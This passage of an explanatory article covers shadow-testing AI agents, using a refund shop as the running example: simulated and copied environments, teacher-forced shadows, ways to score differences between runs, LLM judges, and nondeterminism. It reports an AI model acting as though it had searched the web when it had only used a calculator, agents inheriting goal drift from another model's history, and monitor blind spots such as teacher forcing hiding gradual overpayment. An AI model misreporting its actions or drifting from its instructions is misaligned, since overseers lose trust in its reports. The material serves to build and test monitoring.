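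To measure realism, they showed a judge model one real and one simulated ending and asked which was real. With none of these aids, the simulated ending fooled the judge 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it fooled the judge 49.5% of the time, so the judge did about as well as it would have by guessing. However, the researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge, and the simulator and judge both used GPT-5.4. More importantly, a plausible result isn't necessarily correct. If an order's true price is £40, a simulated record showing £45 looks just as realistic but would change the refund.

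Williams and colleagues also found that the original session helped less when the new model took a very different path. A simulator therefore has the least information to work from when the two agents diverge most, and the operator should place less trust in what the shadow does after that point.

Their separate study of ChatGPT conversations shows how much a mismatched environment can matter. They used test runs to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave after release, then compared the forecasts with what happened. The worst forecast was for how often the model would use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find the cause, they reran GPT-5.4 on its own past conversations, so that any remaining gap came from the test environment. They estimated that the largest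 error would have been only a factor of about 2.5 if the environment had matched perfectly.

The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference in the software that ran the model, which they have since fixed, rather than the simulated tools. So an operator should run the shadow on the same software and settings as the primary where possible. A model may also act differently if it recognises that its environment is artificial.

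### Copying the environment

A copied environment lets the shadow act on duplicates of the files, programs and databases that the primary uses, so its later steps follow from its own actions. This is practical for a coding agent that works inside one computer. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes a commercial service, E2B, that briefly pauses a sandbox, saves its files and memory, and can start a new sandbox from that point.

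The copy has to include everything the agent's work depends on. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) gives the example of a running Python program with an open connection to a database. If engineers copied only the program, both copies would be connected to the same database, and the shadow's changes would appear in the primary's records.

Outside services are the main obstacle, because the shop can't duplicate its payment company or a customer's inbox. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that restoring only the local part of an agent's environment can leave the environment inconsistent. Suppose an agent corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report about the corrections. Restoring only the local files removes the report but leaves the corrections in place.

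Planarian deals with this through compensating actions, which undo earlier changes. Before the agent alters a database row, for example, the software saves the old values so it can restore them. This helps recover from a primary's mistakes, but a shadow shouldn't make the change at all. If it paid £400 and then reversed the payment, the customer would see both transactions, and no compensating action can unsend an email. So even in a copied environment, the shop has to block or simulate calls to outside services.

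Arize warns that a full sandbox also drifts from the production system unless someone is responsible for keeping it current. If the shop changes its returns window from 30 to 60 days and nobody updates the sandbox, the shadow will refuse refunds that the primary correctly pays.

### Customer data in a second system

Every method that gives the shadow realistic inputs also gives it real customers' data. A complaint about a kettle may contain a name, a home address and part of a card number. If the shadow runs on another company's model, that company receives this information too. Another copy goes into the log of proposed actions, where it may remain long after the refund. Arize points out that the rules on retention, redaction and access apply to the shadow as well as the primary.

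Getting permission may be another obstacle. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* notes that capturing the full content of production traffic generally requires users' explicit consent. The study instead recorded agents working on public test tasks.

Operators can reduce the exposure by removing personal details. OpenAI's researchers did so before using the ChatGPT conversations in their tests, and Chawla and Koul's software removes secrets before it saves a recording. But if operators remove details only from the shadow's input, the two agents no longer get the same input. The shop could replace each card number with a consistent label, such as "card A", and still check whether both agents paid the same card. It couldn't do this with every address, because the refund might depend on whether the customer lives abroad.

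### Free-running and teacher-forced shadows

Even with a perfect copy of the environment, the operator has to decide which history the shadow continues from. A free-running shadow continues from its own earlier actions. A teacher-forced shadow receives the primary's past actions at every step and proposes only the next one. Suppose the primary looks up an order, but the shadow proposes asking for a photograph first. At the next step, a free-running shadow's history shows that it asked for the photograph, while a teacher-forced shadow's history shows that it looked up the order.

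Free running has a problem in long tasks, because small differences compound. Suppose two healthy agents have a 5% chance of a harmless disagreement at each step, such as checking the refund rules before the order instead of after it. If the chance is the same at every step, the share of 20-step runs in which they never disagree is:

```
0.95^20 ≈ 0.36
```

Only 36% of the runs agree at every step. If free-running agents never agree again after their first disagreement, about 7.8 of the 20 steps will differ on average. With teacher forcing, the average is one, because the shadow returns to the primary's history after each disagreement. The chance of at least one disagreement is still 64%, but one disagreement no longer causes many more. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses teacher forcing for this reason.

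A 5% rate may be optimistic. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 100 tasks and compared their sequences of actions. Claude's runs agreed 74% of the time at the second step, whereas a 5% rate would imply about 90%. Llama's agreed only 13% of the time at the third step. Some of these differences would disappear under a more forgiving comparison, such as one that counted two search queries as the same if they meant the same thing.

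Repeated runs also tend to diverge early. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that 60% of first divergences between repeated runs occurred within the first two steps. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that runs of the same agent on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and that these small differences grew into different ways of solving the problem. A free-running shadow may therefore spend most of a long task on a different path from the primary simply because of random variation.

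*Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* recorded complete agent sessions on 40 hardware design tasks and 40 cybersecurity tasks, then compared each recording with a replay and with a fresh live run. At the 95th percentile, replays used up to 1.18 times as many input tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads) as the recording, while live runs used up to 4.98 times as many. The typical session differed much less, so the large gap comes from a minority of runs that went on far longer than the original.

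These figures measure the load on the computers that serve the model, not how well the agent behaved. The replay also stays close to the recording partly because the software returned recorded tool results and usually forced the model to call the recorded tool. The tools called at each step overlapped by 0.87 to 0.90 in replays, compared with 0.20 to 0.30 in live re-runs. A shadow can't use this kind of forcing, because it would prevent the model from choosing a different tool. Teacher forcing still allows that choice, since it fixes only the earlier steps.

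Teacher forcing also suits conversations because a free-running shadow never gets an answer to its own question unless the operator simulates the customer as well. If the primary asks the customer for a photograph and the shadow would have asked for an order number, the customer sends a photograph. Williams and colleagues kept the earlier conversation fixed and generated only the next response. In preliminary experiments, they found no meaningful benefit from simulating several turns.

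### Gradual departures that teacher forcing hides

Teacher forcing makes the shadow continue from the primary's choices, including its bad ones. Suppose the refund agent handles a series of claims for broken £40 kettles in one long session, and adds a little more compensation each time. The teacher-forced shadow sees the earlier payments in its history and treats them as precedents, proposing the same amount as the last one. The free-running shadow sees only its own payments and keeps proposing £40. With the earlier rule, which divides the difference by the larger amount, the scores are:

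| Claim | Primary | Teacher-forced shadow | Score | Free-running shadow | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £45 | £40 | 0.11 | £40 | 0.11 |
| 2 | £52 | £45 | 0.13 | £40 | 0.23 |
| 3 | £60 | £52 | 0.13 | £40 | 0.33 |
| 4 | £68 | £60 | 0.12 | £40 | 0.41 |

With a threshold of 0.2, the free-running shadow raises an alert at the second claim. The teacher-forced shadow never raises one, even though the primary is overpaying by £28 by the fourth claim.

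Arike and colleagues (2025) found in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* that the agents they tested tended to drift gradually from their instructions over long simulated tasks with competing pressures. They attributed part of this drift to the agents increasingly copying patterns in their own histories.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues then tested something very close to teacher forcing in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026). An agent managed a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders pushed it towards cutting emissions. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted from its instructions over 30 steps. Newer models showed almost no drift when they ran the fund from the start, but several continued the drift when they took over from GPT-4o-mini for another ten steps with its history in their context. Qwen3-235B and the standard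 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

A shadow that would have stayed on course by itself may therefore agree with a drifting primary once it reads the primary's history. The experiment doesn't show how often this would happen in a real shop, because it used simulated investments and models that are no longer current. In a second simulation, of a hospital emergency room, the effect depended heavily on the setting. The newer models also inherited the older one's investments along with its history, so they had more to undo.

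Mistakes can spread through a history in the same way. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) inserted errors into a model's earlier turns and found that the model then made more errors. Larger models had the same problem, but the Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not. A teacher-forced shadow without this resistance could become less accurate just when the primary starts making mistakes. A free-running shadow doesn't have the primary's mistakes in its history, but it can accumulate its own.

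Teacher forcing is also a poor test of whether a candidate could finish the job alone. *DigiData* (2025) tested mobile phone agents with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Given a fixed history, they chose the right next action almost equally often, but their success rates on complete tasks differed significantly. A shop that promoted its new refund agent because it matched the old one step by step would still not know how well the new agent recovers from its own errors.

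*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) proposes an intermediate design. The history keeps the tested model's own reasoning whenever its action exactly matches the reference, and uses the reference's record otherwise. This makes the history more like one the model would have produced itself. But any action that differs still returns the model to the reference path, so this design wouldn't reveal the growing kettle payments.

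The shop could catch those by running a teacher-forced shadow on every claim and a free-running shadow on a sample of long sessions. The free-running shadow would suit a batch of separate claims, because each new claim arrives regardless of what the agent paid on the last one. To limit the effect of harmless drift, the shop could compare the total paid by the end of the session and ignore the order in which the two agents looked things up.

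## Measuring the difference between two runs

The rule in the first refund example compared one payment with another. A complete run also contains lookups and messages, and a measure can easily give these more weight than the payment. Suppose a customer in the United States returns a toaster that cost $80. The shop's current agent is the primary, and a new version is on trial as the shadow:

| Step | Primary | Shadow |
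|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up order 5120 | Checks the refund policy |
| 2 | Checks the refund policy | Looks up order 5120 |
| 3 | Refunds $80 | Refunds $800 |
| 4 | Emails "Your refund is on its way" | Emails "Your refund is on its way" |

Both agents read the order and the policy before paying, so the swap at the start is harmless, but the $800 refund is not. Yet some common measures give the swap a high score and the refund no score.

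### Wording

The simplest test is whether the two outputs match exactly. Software first normalises the format, so that `80`, `80.00` and `"$80"` become the same value and differences in spacing or capital letters disappear. This works well for amounts and order numbers but badly for prose, because "Your refund is on its way" and "We have sent your refund" don't match.

For prose, engineers often use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Cosine similarity measures how closely two such lists, a and b, point in the same direction:

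```
similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)
```

Texts with similar meanings usually score close to 1, and unrelated texts score much lower. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives code for a test that applies this measure to an agent's final output. The test also requires the agent to call the same tools in the same order as in an approved run.

The two emails about the toaster are identical, so both measures show perfect agreement. If the emails stated the amount, an exact-match comparison would catch the difference, but the embeddings might stay very similar because the texts differ by a single zero. As with the hijacked web servers, a normal reply can accompany a wrong action. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) points out that an agent's closing message is often only the agent's own report of what it did.

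### Tool names and the order of steps

The shop could compare tool calls instead. One simple measure divides the number of distinct tools that both agents used by the number that either used. Here both agents used the same four tools, so the score is 4/4 and the runs look identical. If the shadow had never checked the policy, the score would be 3/4.

High overlap in tool calls may not mean much, since nearly any agent that handles a refund has to look up the order and pay the customer. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) separates the tools that appear in every successful run of a task from those that appear in only some, because the shared tools inflate the similarity between models. Leaving out the shared tools makes sense in a study of whether models have similar habits, but a shop can't leave out the refund call, because that call pays out the money.

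Edit distance takes order into account. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. To turn the primary's sequence of tool names into the shadow's, we replace the order lookup with the policy check and the policy check with the order lookup, so the distance is 2. Many studies, including *CostBench* (2025), divide the distance by the length of the longer run, which here gives 2/4 = 0.5.

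So half of the run appears to differ, but only because of the harmless swap. The tenfold refund adds nothing to the distance because both agents called the refund tool. If the shadow had used the primary's order and still refunded $800, the distance would be 0. That run would also pass the test in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, since the tool sequence and the email would both match.

Pairing steps by their position has a similar problem. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, compare the first action of one run with the first action of the other, the second with the second, and so on. A language model scores each pair 0 if the actions are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the relationship is unclear. Each later step then counts for 0.8 times as much as the one before. For the toaster, this gives:

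```
swap:    1 + 0.8      = 1.80
refund:  0.8² × 1     = 0.64
email:   0.8³ × 0     = 0
total                 = 2.44
```

The swap contributes almost three times as much as the refund. Abichandani and colleagues describe the same effect with two runs that book a hotel and a flight in opposite orders, where the first two pairs count as contradictions although both runs end with the same confirmation. They designed the measure to train agents to behave consistently, and penalising a change of order may be reasonable for that purpose. The measure suits a refund monitor poorly, because agents usually pay near the end of a run, where differences count least.

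The order of some calls still matters. A shadow that pays before checking the policy has made a serious error, even if the amount is right. *AgentSkiller* (2026) allows independent calls in any order and harmless extra searches. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) also requires an agent to have relevant evidence about the right item before it makes a consequential call, so looking up order 5121 doesn't justify a refund on order 5120.

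A shop can write such conditions as rules. The documentation of *shadow-diff 3.2.3*, an open tool for comparing recorded agent runs, gives an example rule that the agent must confirm the amount before issuing a refund. For the toaster, the rule would require both lookups before the payment, in either order.

### Arguments

*AgentLTL* (2026) extends edit distance to the arguments of a call. Inserting a call, deleting one or substituting a different tool each costs 1, and calling the same tool with different arguments costs 0.5. The toaster runs now score 2.5, which includes 0.5 for the refund, but the swap still accounts for 80% of the total. The size of a difference in arguments doesn't affect the score, so a shadow that refunded $80.01 would also score 2.5.

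A better comparison compares each argument according to its type. Order numbers and recipients must match exactly. Decimal numbers need a small tolerance, which is 0.0001 in *AgentSkiller*. For amounts, the earlier refund rule gives 720/800 = 0.9. It also gives 0.9 for refunds of $8 and $80, where the second agent would overpay by only $72, so the shop may want to record the difference in dollars as well.

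A summary score can also hide changes to a tool call's arguments. In a demonstration in the *shadow-diff* documentation, the summary line for tool calls showed no change, but a more detailed list in the same output showed that a file search had gained an extra argument. The extra argument may well have been harmless, but someone who read only the summary line would have missed it.

### Resources touched

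The shop can also compare the orders, accounts, files and people that each run read or changed. Both toaster runs involve the same order, customer and card, so this comparison shows no difference. It would show one if the shadow sent the money to another card or opened a second customer's record, differences that a comparison of tool names would not show.

Listing the new resources is better than calculating the overlap. If both agents read the same 100 records and the shadow also reads one belonging to a stranger, the overlap is still 100/101, or 99%, even though the extra record may be the only difference that matters.

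Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *DriftNet*, use similar information to find prompt injections in a single recorded run. Their detector's input includes whether an action targets someone outside the user's known contacts, because the text of a step doesn't show whether forwarding a document is normal work or theft. On a synthetic benchmark, it had an F1 score (which combines missed attacks and false alarms) of 0.983 out of 1. The researchers caution that a simple lookup of the identities in that benchmark reaches 86% accuracy. The contact list is the useful part for a shadow. If only one agent writes to an address that isn't on the list, the shop should find out why.

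### The final state

An operator can ignore the steps and compare the state of the environment at the end of each run. In the toaster example, one database shows a refund of $80 and the other a refund of $800. The swap doesn't affect the final state, so this comparison finds only the difference that matters, the refund amount.

The shadow's refund never took place, so the shop has to work out what the final state would have been after the shadow's run. τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tests that Bouchard and Chauhan used, shows one way to do this. It replays a run's tool calls in a fresh copy of the environment, then computes a hash, a short code that changes if any of the data changes, from the resulting database. It compares this hash with the hash of a reference state.

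This method allows different ways of reaching the same result. *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026) gives the example of an agent that should add 20 units of fuel to a tank. Adding 10 units twice leaves the same amount in the tank, but a strict comparison of actions would penalise it. Adding 20 and then another 10 includes the correct action but leaves the wrong amount. In the toaster case, two $40 refunds would give the customer the correct total of $80, but a second refund after the correct $80 one would make the total too high.

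However, a hash can be too sensitive. If the payment system gives every refund a random transaction number, two correct $80 refunds produce different hashes. *AgentSkiller* avoids this by comparing the changes each run made to the starting state instead of the complete final states. This also helps in live systems, where other customers' orders may change while the agents are working.

Comparing final states also misses several kinds of fault. Reading a stranger's record leaves the database unchanged. An agent that skips the policy check but still pays the right amount leaves the same final state as one that does the check. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that a single check of the final state overlooks efficiency and the quality of the interaction. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) points out that a pass or fail doesn't show where a run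 went wrong. A reviewer who learns only that two databases differ still has to read both runs.

*RealGUINoise* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate screens, combines steps and states by treating each step as a unit made up of the state before, the action and the state after. It then calculates an edit distance over these units. For the order database, the swap adds 2 to the distance and the refund step adds 1. The email adds another 1 because the two agents send it from different states. The refund now counts as much as the swap, but only because the error carries over into the next step. If the agents had issued the refund last, it would have added only 1.

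### Weighting differences by their consequences

None of these measures has any information about how much a wrong refund costs. The shop has to supply it. A simple method gives each tool a weight and multiplies it by the difference in arguments:

```
severity = weight of the tool × difference in its arguments

lookups:  0.1 × 0    = 0      (matched in either order)
refund:   10  × 0.9  = 9
email:    1   × 0    = 0
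```

The weights are invented, but the shop could base real ones on how much a mistake would cost and whether staff could undo it. The table shows each measure for three versions of the shadow's run: one with only the swap, one with only the $800 refund, and the original with both.

| Measure | Swap only | $800 refund only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the email | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set of tool names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
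| Resources touched | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit distance over tool names | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Edit distance with *AgentLTL*'s costs | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Pairing by position | 1.8 | 0.64 | 2.44 |
| Edit distance over states and actions | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Final state | Same | Different | Different |
| Weighted by consequence | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Researchers have used weights before, though not always for this purpose. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) penalizes inserting or deleting a tool more heavily if the tool is central to a network of interdependent tools. This weight reflects a tool's importance to the workflow rather than the damage it can do. In a refund shop, the order lookup could easily get a higher weight than the refund, because so many other tasks begin with a lookup.

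Adding up the severities is also a problem, because nine harmlessly reworded emails, each with a severity of 1, would score as much as the $800 refund. The shop can avoid this by using the highest single severity in a run, or by reporting each kind of difference separately. The *shadow-diff* tool takes the second approach, reporting nine measures that include response meaning, tool calls, refusals and cost. But its demonstration labels both a rise in response time from 98 to 412 and a rise in refusals "severe". These labels reflect how far a number moved, so the shop would still need its own rules about which changes harm customers.

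The score is also the same whichever agent proposed the larger refund. In the toaster example, the shop blocked the $800 payment, so the difference is a warning about the new version. If the primary had paid $800 and the shadow had proposed $80, the severity would still be 9, but the shop would have lost $720.

### Language models as judges of equivalence

Some differences are hard to score with fixed rules. One agent may write "NYC" where the other writes "New York", or the two may close a case with different but equally good explanations. An operator can ask a language model whether the two outputs are equivalent. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) prompts a model to consider whether two calls use the same tool, whether their values mean the same thing, and whether the user would get the same result.

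Abichandani and colleagues checked how GPT-4.1 performed this task. Of 343 pairs that used the same tool with different arguments, it judged 6.1% to be equivalent. Some of those judgements may have been right, since different arguments can have the same effect. It also judged 2.3% of the 1,602 identical pairs to be contradictory, which was clearly an error. A program that tests for exact matches would have got all of the identical pairs right, so it makes sense to run one first and give the judge only the remaining pairs. The researchers also labelled 30 pairs by hand and agreed with the model on 29 of them (96.7%), but 30 pairs are too few to reveal rare errors.

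GPT-4.1 agreed with four other large language models on 95% to 98% of sampled pairs, but it agreed with an older kind of language classifier on only 41.6%. Large models often share mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove they were right.

Bouchard and Chauhan tested a judge that read the transcripts of two whole runs and decided whether they reached the same outcome. They checked its answers against the actual database for 1,365 pairs of airline and retail runs. The judge recognised 93% of the truly equivalent pairs, and it was right 88% of the time when it called a pair equivalent. The most important figure for a shop would be the share of real differences the judge missed, which depends on how many pairs were truly equivalent. If half were, it would have missed about 13%.

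The test left out pairs in which both runs failed, because the database check couldn't show whether they had failed in the same way. These pairs matter to a shadow operator, since different mistakes by the two agents should trigger an alert.

Judges can be too strict or too lenient. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge that graded answers to legal questions agreed with human raters 88.3% of the time, and nearly all its errors came from being too strict. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a judge that graded answers to Brazilian university entrance exams agreed with two reviewers 89.5% and 87% of the time, while the reviewers agreed with each other 94.5% of the time. Its most common error was to accept an answer that the reviewers rejected. If the agents handle refunds for a shop, a strict judge wastes a reviewer's time, while a lenient one could let an $800 refund through. The judges in both studies compared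 answers with an official solution, so these agreement rates may not apply when a judge compares two agent runs.

Finer judgements are less reliable. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) had a judge score how well lists of five answers agreed in meaning. The judge gave the same score as two experts on 66% of 100 lists and came within one point on 91%. A team could use such a score to find runs that differ greatly, but small changes in the score mean little.

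The order of the texts can also affect the result. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) asked a small model which of two English texts was better, then swapped the texts and asked again. The model chose the same text only 63% of the time. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reduces this problem by asking twice and averaging the scores. A monitor could also send a pair to a reviewer whenever the two answers conflict.

KC also warns of "argument blindness", in which a judge fails to notice that a run passes the wrong values to a tool. The project includes tests for this but reports no results from them. A shop can avoid this risk for amounts of money by using a few lines of code to compare $80 with $800, and the judge is more useful for checking the email.

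### Do these differences predict failure?

Bouchard and Chauhan also tested whether disagreement between runs predicts failure. They gave five models tasks from four sets and compared one run of each task with three others by the same model. To measure how well low agreement predicted that the first run had failed, they used AUROC, the chance that a successful run gets a higher agreement score than a failed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect measure gives 1.

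Simple comparisons of tool names did about as well as a judge that read both transcripts. The best tool-name measure averaged 0.705, the judge 0.686, and comparing final messages 0.603. The tool-name figure has an advantage because it uses the best of four measures for each model and task set. Comparing only the first action was close to useless on the customer-service tasks, since most runs began with a message to the user.

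This doesn't mean tool names are enough for a refund monitor. The study tested whether agents that fail also tend to behave inconsistently, and an agent can consistently call the right tools with the wrong amount. The judge was also less reliable when a model usually failed. For one model that succeeded on 11% of telecom tasks, the judge's AUROC was 0.34, worse than guessing. Across the customer-service tasks, the judge found the same outcome in 40% of pairs where both runs failed, so agreement sometimes meant the model had repeated its mistake.

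### Regression tests for agents

Developers also use these measures to compare a new version's runs with stored runs of an earlier version. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends repeating such tests whenever the model, the prompts, the search ranking or the underlying documents change. It proposes checking for broken constraints, such as new factual errors or leaks of sensitive data, without requiring identical text.

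The *shadow-diff* documentation demonstrates this with a refund agent. The new version's instructions leave out a line that told the agent to confirm every refund first. The tool finds that all three recorded runs now break the confirmation rule and identifies the change to the instructions as the main cause. The developers built the example themselves, so it shows how the tool works but not how often it would find a real fault.

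A test can't detect changes in the parts of a system it holds fixed. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) replace the model's replies with prepared ones, which makes tests of the surrounding software repeatable. Such a test can show that the refund tool rejects an amount above the purchase price, but not that a new model has started to propose $800, because the new model never runs. Full replay has a similar limit on the software side. When Chawla and Koul deliberately damaged their corrections, full replay couldn't detect the damage, while tests that ran the corrected code did.

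*AgentAssay* (2026) argues that most existing tools measure an agent's quality at one moment and lack a formal method for detecting regressions between versions. Detecting regressions requires repeated runs, which are expensive, so *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) studies how to use earlier runs to choose a smaller set of tests. It considers cases where nothing changes, where the model changes, and where the framework around the model changes. A new framework can alter the agent's whole approach to problems, so earlier runs may no longer represent it. After such a change, a shop would do better to compare final states than steps, because two sound agents may reach the same $80 refund with few steps in common.

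## Telling a real difference from random variation

Suppose the shop's two agents propose different refunds for the same complaint. They may treat such complaints differently, or the primary might have proposed the shadow's amount on another run. One pair of runs isn't enough to tell which.

### Why one model gives different answers

A language model writes its output one token at a time. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software running the model turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw a token at random. After "refund $", for example, a model might write "80" in 97% of runs and "40" in most of the rest. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the token with the highest score. A number called the seed determines the random draws, so reusing it repeats them.

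An agent at temperature 0 usually doesn't give the same answer every time, though in theory it should. In a test described in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", which is also correct.

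The differences came from rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. With three digits of precision:

```
(1000 + 4) + 4  →  1000 + 4  →  1000
1000 + (4 + 4)  →  1000 + 8  →  1010
```

A model's scores come from very large sums of this kind. To save time, a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size varies with demand. The software on the chip divides the sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding. The refund agent's scores can therefore depend very slightly on how many other customers are using the same server.

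When the lab repeated the same matrix multiplication on the same data, it got exactly the same result every time. This counts against another explanation engineers often gave for the variation, that parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order. A server would also repeat its answers if it received identical batches, but a single customer can't control the other requests in the batch.

The rounding matters only when two tokens have nearly equal scores, but one changed token can have large effects. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to a small Llama model, first one at a time and then in changing batches. The two answers to a request commonly matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first mismatch, most pairs hardly matched again, because each token depends on the ones before it. In an agent, the changed token may also lead to a different tool call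 and a different result for the agent to read.

Lowering the temperature does not reliably reduce random variation. Bjarnason and colleagues repeated their coding tests ten times in each configuration and found that temperature 0 never reduced the variation in success rates. With one model, the variation rose from 0.7% to 1.2%. They warn that a gain of three percentage points on a single run of the tests could be pure chance.

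### The price of repeatable answers

Thinking Machines Lab's fix makes the chip add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, a property called batch invariance. With the fix, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. However, the fix slows the model down. In a separate test with a smaller model, the standard software answered 1,000 requests in 26 seconds, the first version of the fix took 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42.

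Other engineers have measured quite different slowdowns. In *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), LMSYS reported an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a program that serves models, and recommended the setting mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Gond and colleagues found that one request needing a repeatable answer also slowed the other ten in its batch, and the server's total output fell by 56%. In *CoRun* (2026), Zhao, Yang and colleagues measured losses of up to 74%. vLLM, another serving program, includes the remedy as an option, and its *batch invariance* page lists the models its developers have tested.

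Other methods take less compute. Gond and colleagues let the server generate text quickly in the ordinary way, then recheck short stretches of it in a calculation of fixed size. If a token doesn't match, the server goes back to the last matching one and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction. Requests that don't need repeatable answers skip the check, so this method would suit an operator that shadows only some of its cases. Zhao and colleagues instead fill each batch with dummy entries so that its size stays constant while the model generates text. Their servers handled 15% to 324% more work than batch-invariant ones.

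Their guarantee covers only machines with the same hardware, software and settings, so a shadow on a different type of chip may still differ from the primary because of rounding. A shop that rents its model over the internet usually can't control any of these. A fixed seed can also hide a fault. If the refund agent overpays on one seed in fifty, a test with a single seed has a 98% chance of missing the fault.

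### How consistently agents repeat themselves

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines outcome consistency as succeeding or failing in the same way on repeated attempts, trajectory consistency as taking similar actions in a similar order, and resource consistency as using similar amounts of time and money. An agent can be consistent in one of these respects and inconsistent in another.

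*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* reports 1,140 runs, in which six models attempted 19 office tasks ten times each. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same call. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between repeated runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tool names but only 0.69 for the arguments. Fewer than 5% of the final messages matched exactly. Argument similarity was 0.52 for vague requests, such as one for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, and 0.72 for clearer tasks. A refund shop should therefore expect its agent to vary more between runs on a rambling complaint than on a simple return.

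The study concluded that differences in arguments were mostly harmless because they didn't predict failure. Differences in the sequence of tools did predict it. Tasks with consistent sequences ended correctly 90% of the time, compared with 61% for the others. But many of the differing arguments were search terms, date formats and the wording of messages, so the conclusion may not hold for arguments such as refund amounts.

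Those models date from 2024 and 2025, but current ones vary too. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) ran coding agents on each task five times. The typical standard deviation between runs of the same task was 7.3 points for GPT-6 Astra, 13.6 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 16.9 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra earned full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with nine for Opus 5.5. But Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra.

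Fable 5.1's results varied the most on individual tasks, but its overall benchmark score was the most stable of any model because its good and bad runs cancelled out. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found a similar pattern. When 50 tasks were repeated, the outcome varied on 18% of them for the steadiest model and 46% for the least steady, but the average change over all tasks was close to zero. A shop that checks only its weekly refund total could easily miss that customers with identical complaints are getting different amounts.

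An agent can give the same answer repeatedly and still be wrong. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors fell on questions where its ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions. For Llama, the least consistent of the four models, the figure was 25%. Still, a small difference between the primary and the shadow is easier to detect when each varies little from run to run.

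### Subtracting the primary's self-variation

The shop can measure self-variation by running the primary twice on the same messages, with payments blocked in the second run, and counting how often the proposals differ. It then compares the primary with the shadow in exactly the same way and subtracts:

```
excess = share of primary–shadow pairs that differ
         − share of primary–primary pairs that differ
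```

Suppose two runs of the primary differ on 72 of 400 messages (18%), while the primary and the shadow differ on 84 of 400 (21%), which is three percentage points more. Most of the 84 disagreements would probably have occurred even if the shop had changed nothing. Someone who saw only the second figure might think the new version had a serious problem.

Even that excess may be due to chance, because another 400 messages would give slightly different percentages. The standard error gives the typical size of such chance errors:

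```
standard error = √(0.18 × 0.82 / 400  +  0.21 × 0.79 / 400)
               ≈ 0.028

0.03 / 0.028   ≈ 1.1
```

The gap is about one standard error. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would appear in roughly 28% of such tests, so the result is no evidence that the agents differ. It's also poor evidence that they behave alike, because the data are compatible with a true excess anywhere from about −2.5 to 8.5 points, and most shops would want to know about an excess of eight. The shop would need about 2,700 pairs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a real three-point excess.

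This calculation treats the two sets of pairs as independent. If the shop used the same 400 messages for both, it can get more from the data by counting only the messages that showed a difference in one comparison but not the other. Suppose 40 messages showed a difference in both comparisons, 32 only between the primary's two runs, and 44 only between the primary and the shadow. The primary-shadow comparison then has 12 more differences, with a standard error of about √(32 + 44) ≈ 8.7. This excess is about 1.4 standard errors, which is still inconclusive.

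Subtracting only the primary's self-variation can give the wrong answer when the shadow varies less than the primary. Suppose that on one kind of complaint the primary refunds $80 in 60% of runs and $40 in 40%, while the shadow always refunds $80. Two runs of the primary differ 48% of the time, but the primary and the shadow differ only 40% of the time. The subtraction gives an excess of −8 points, even though the agents behave differently.

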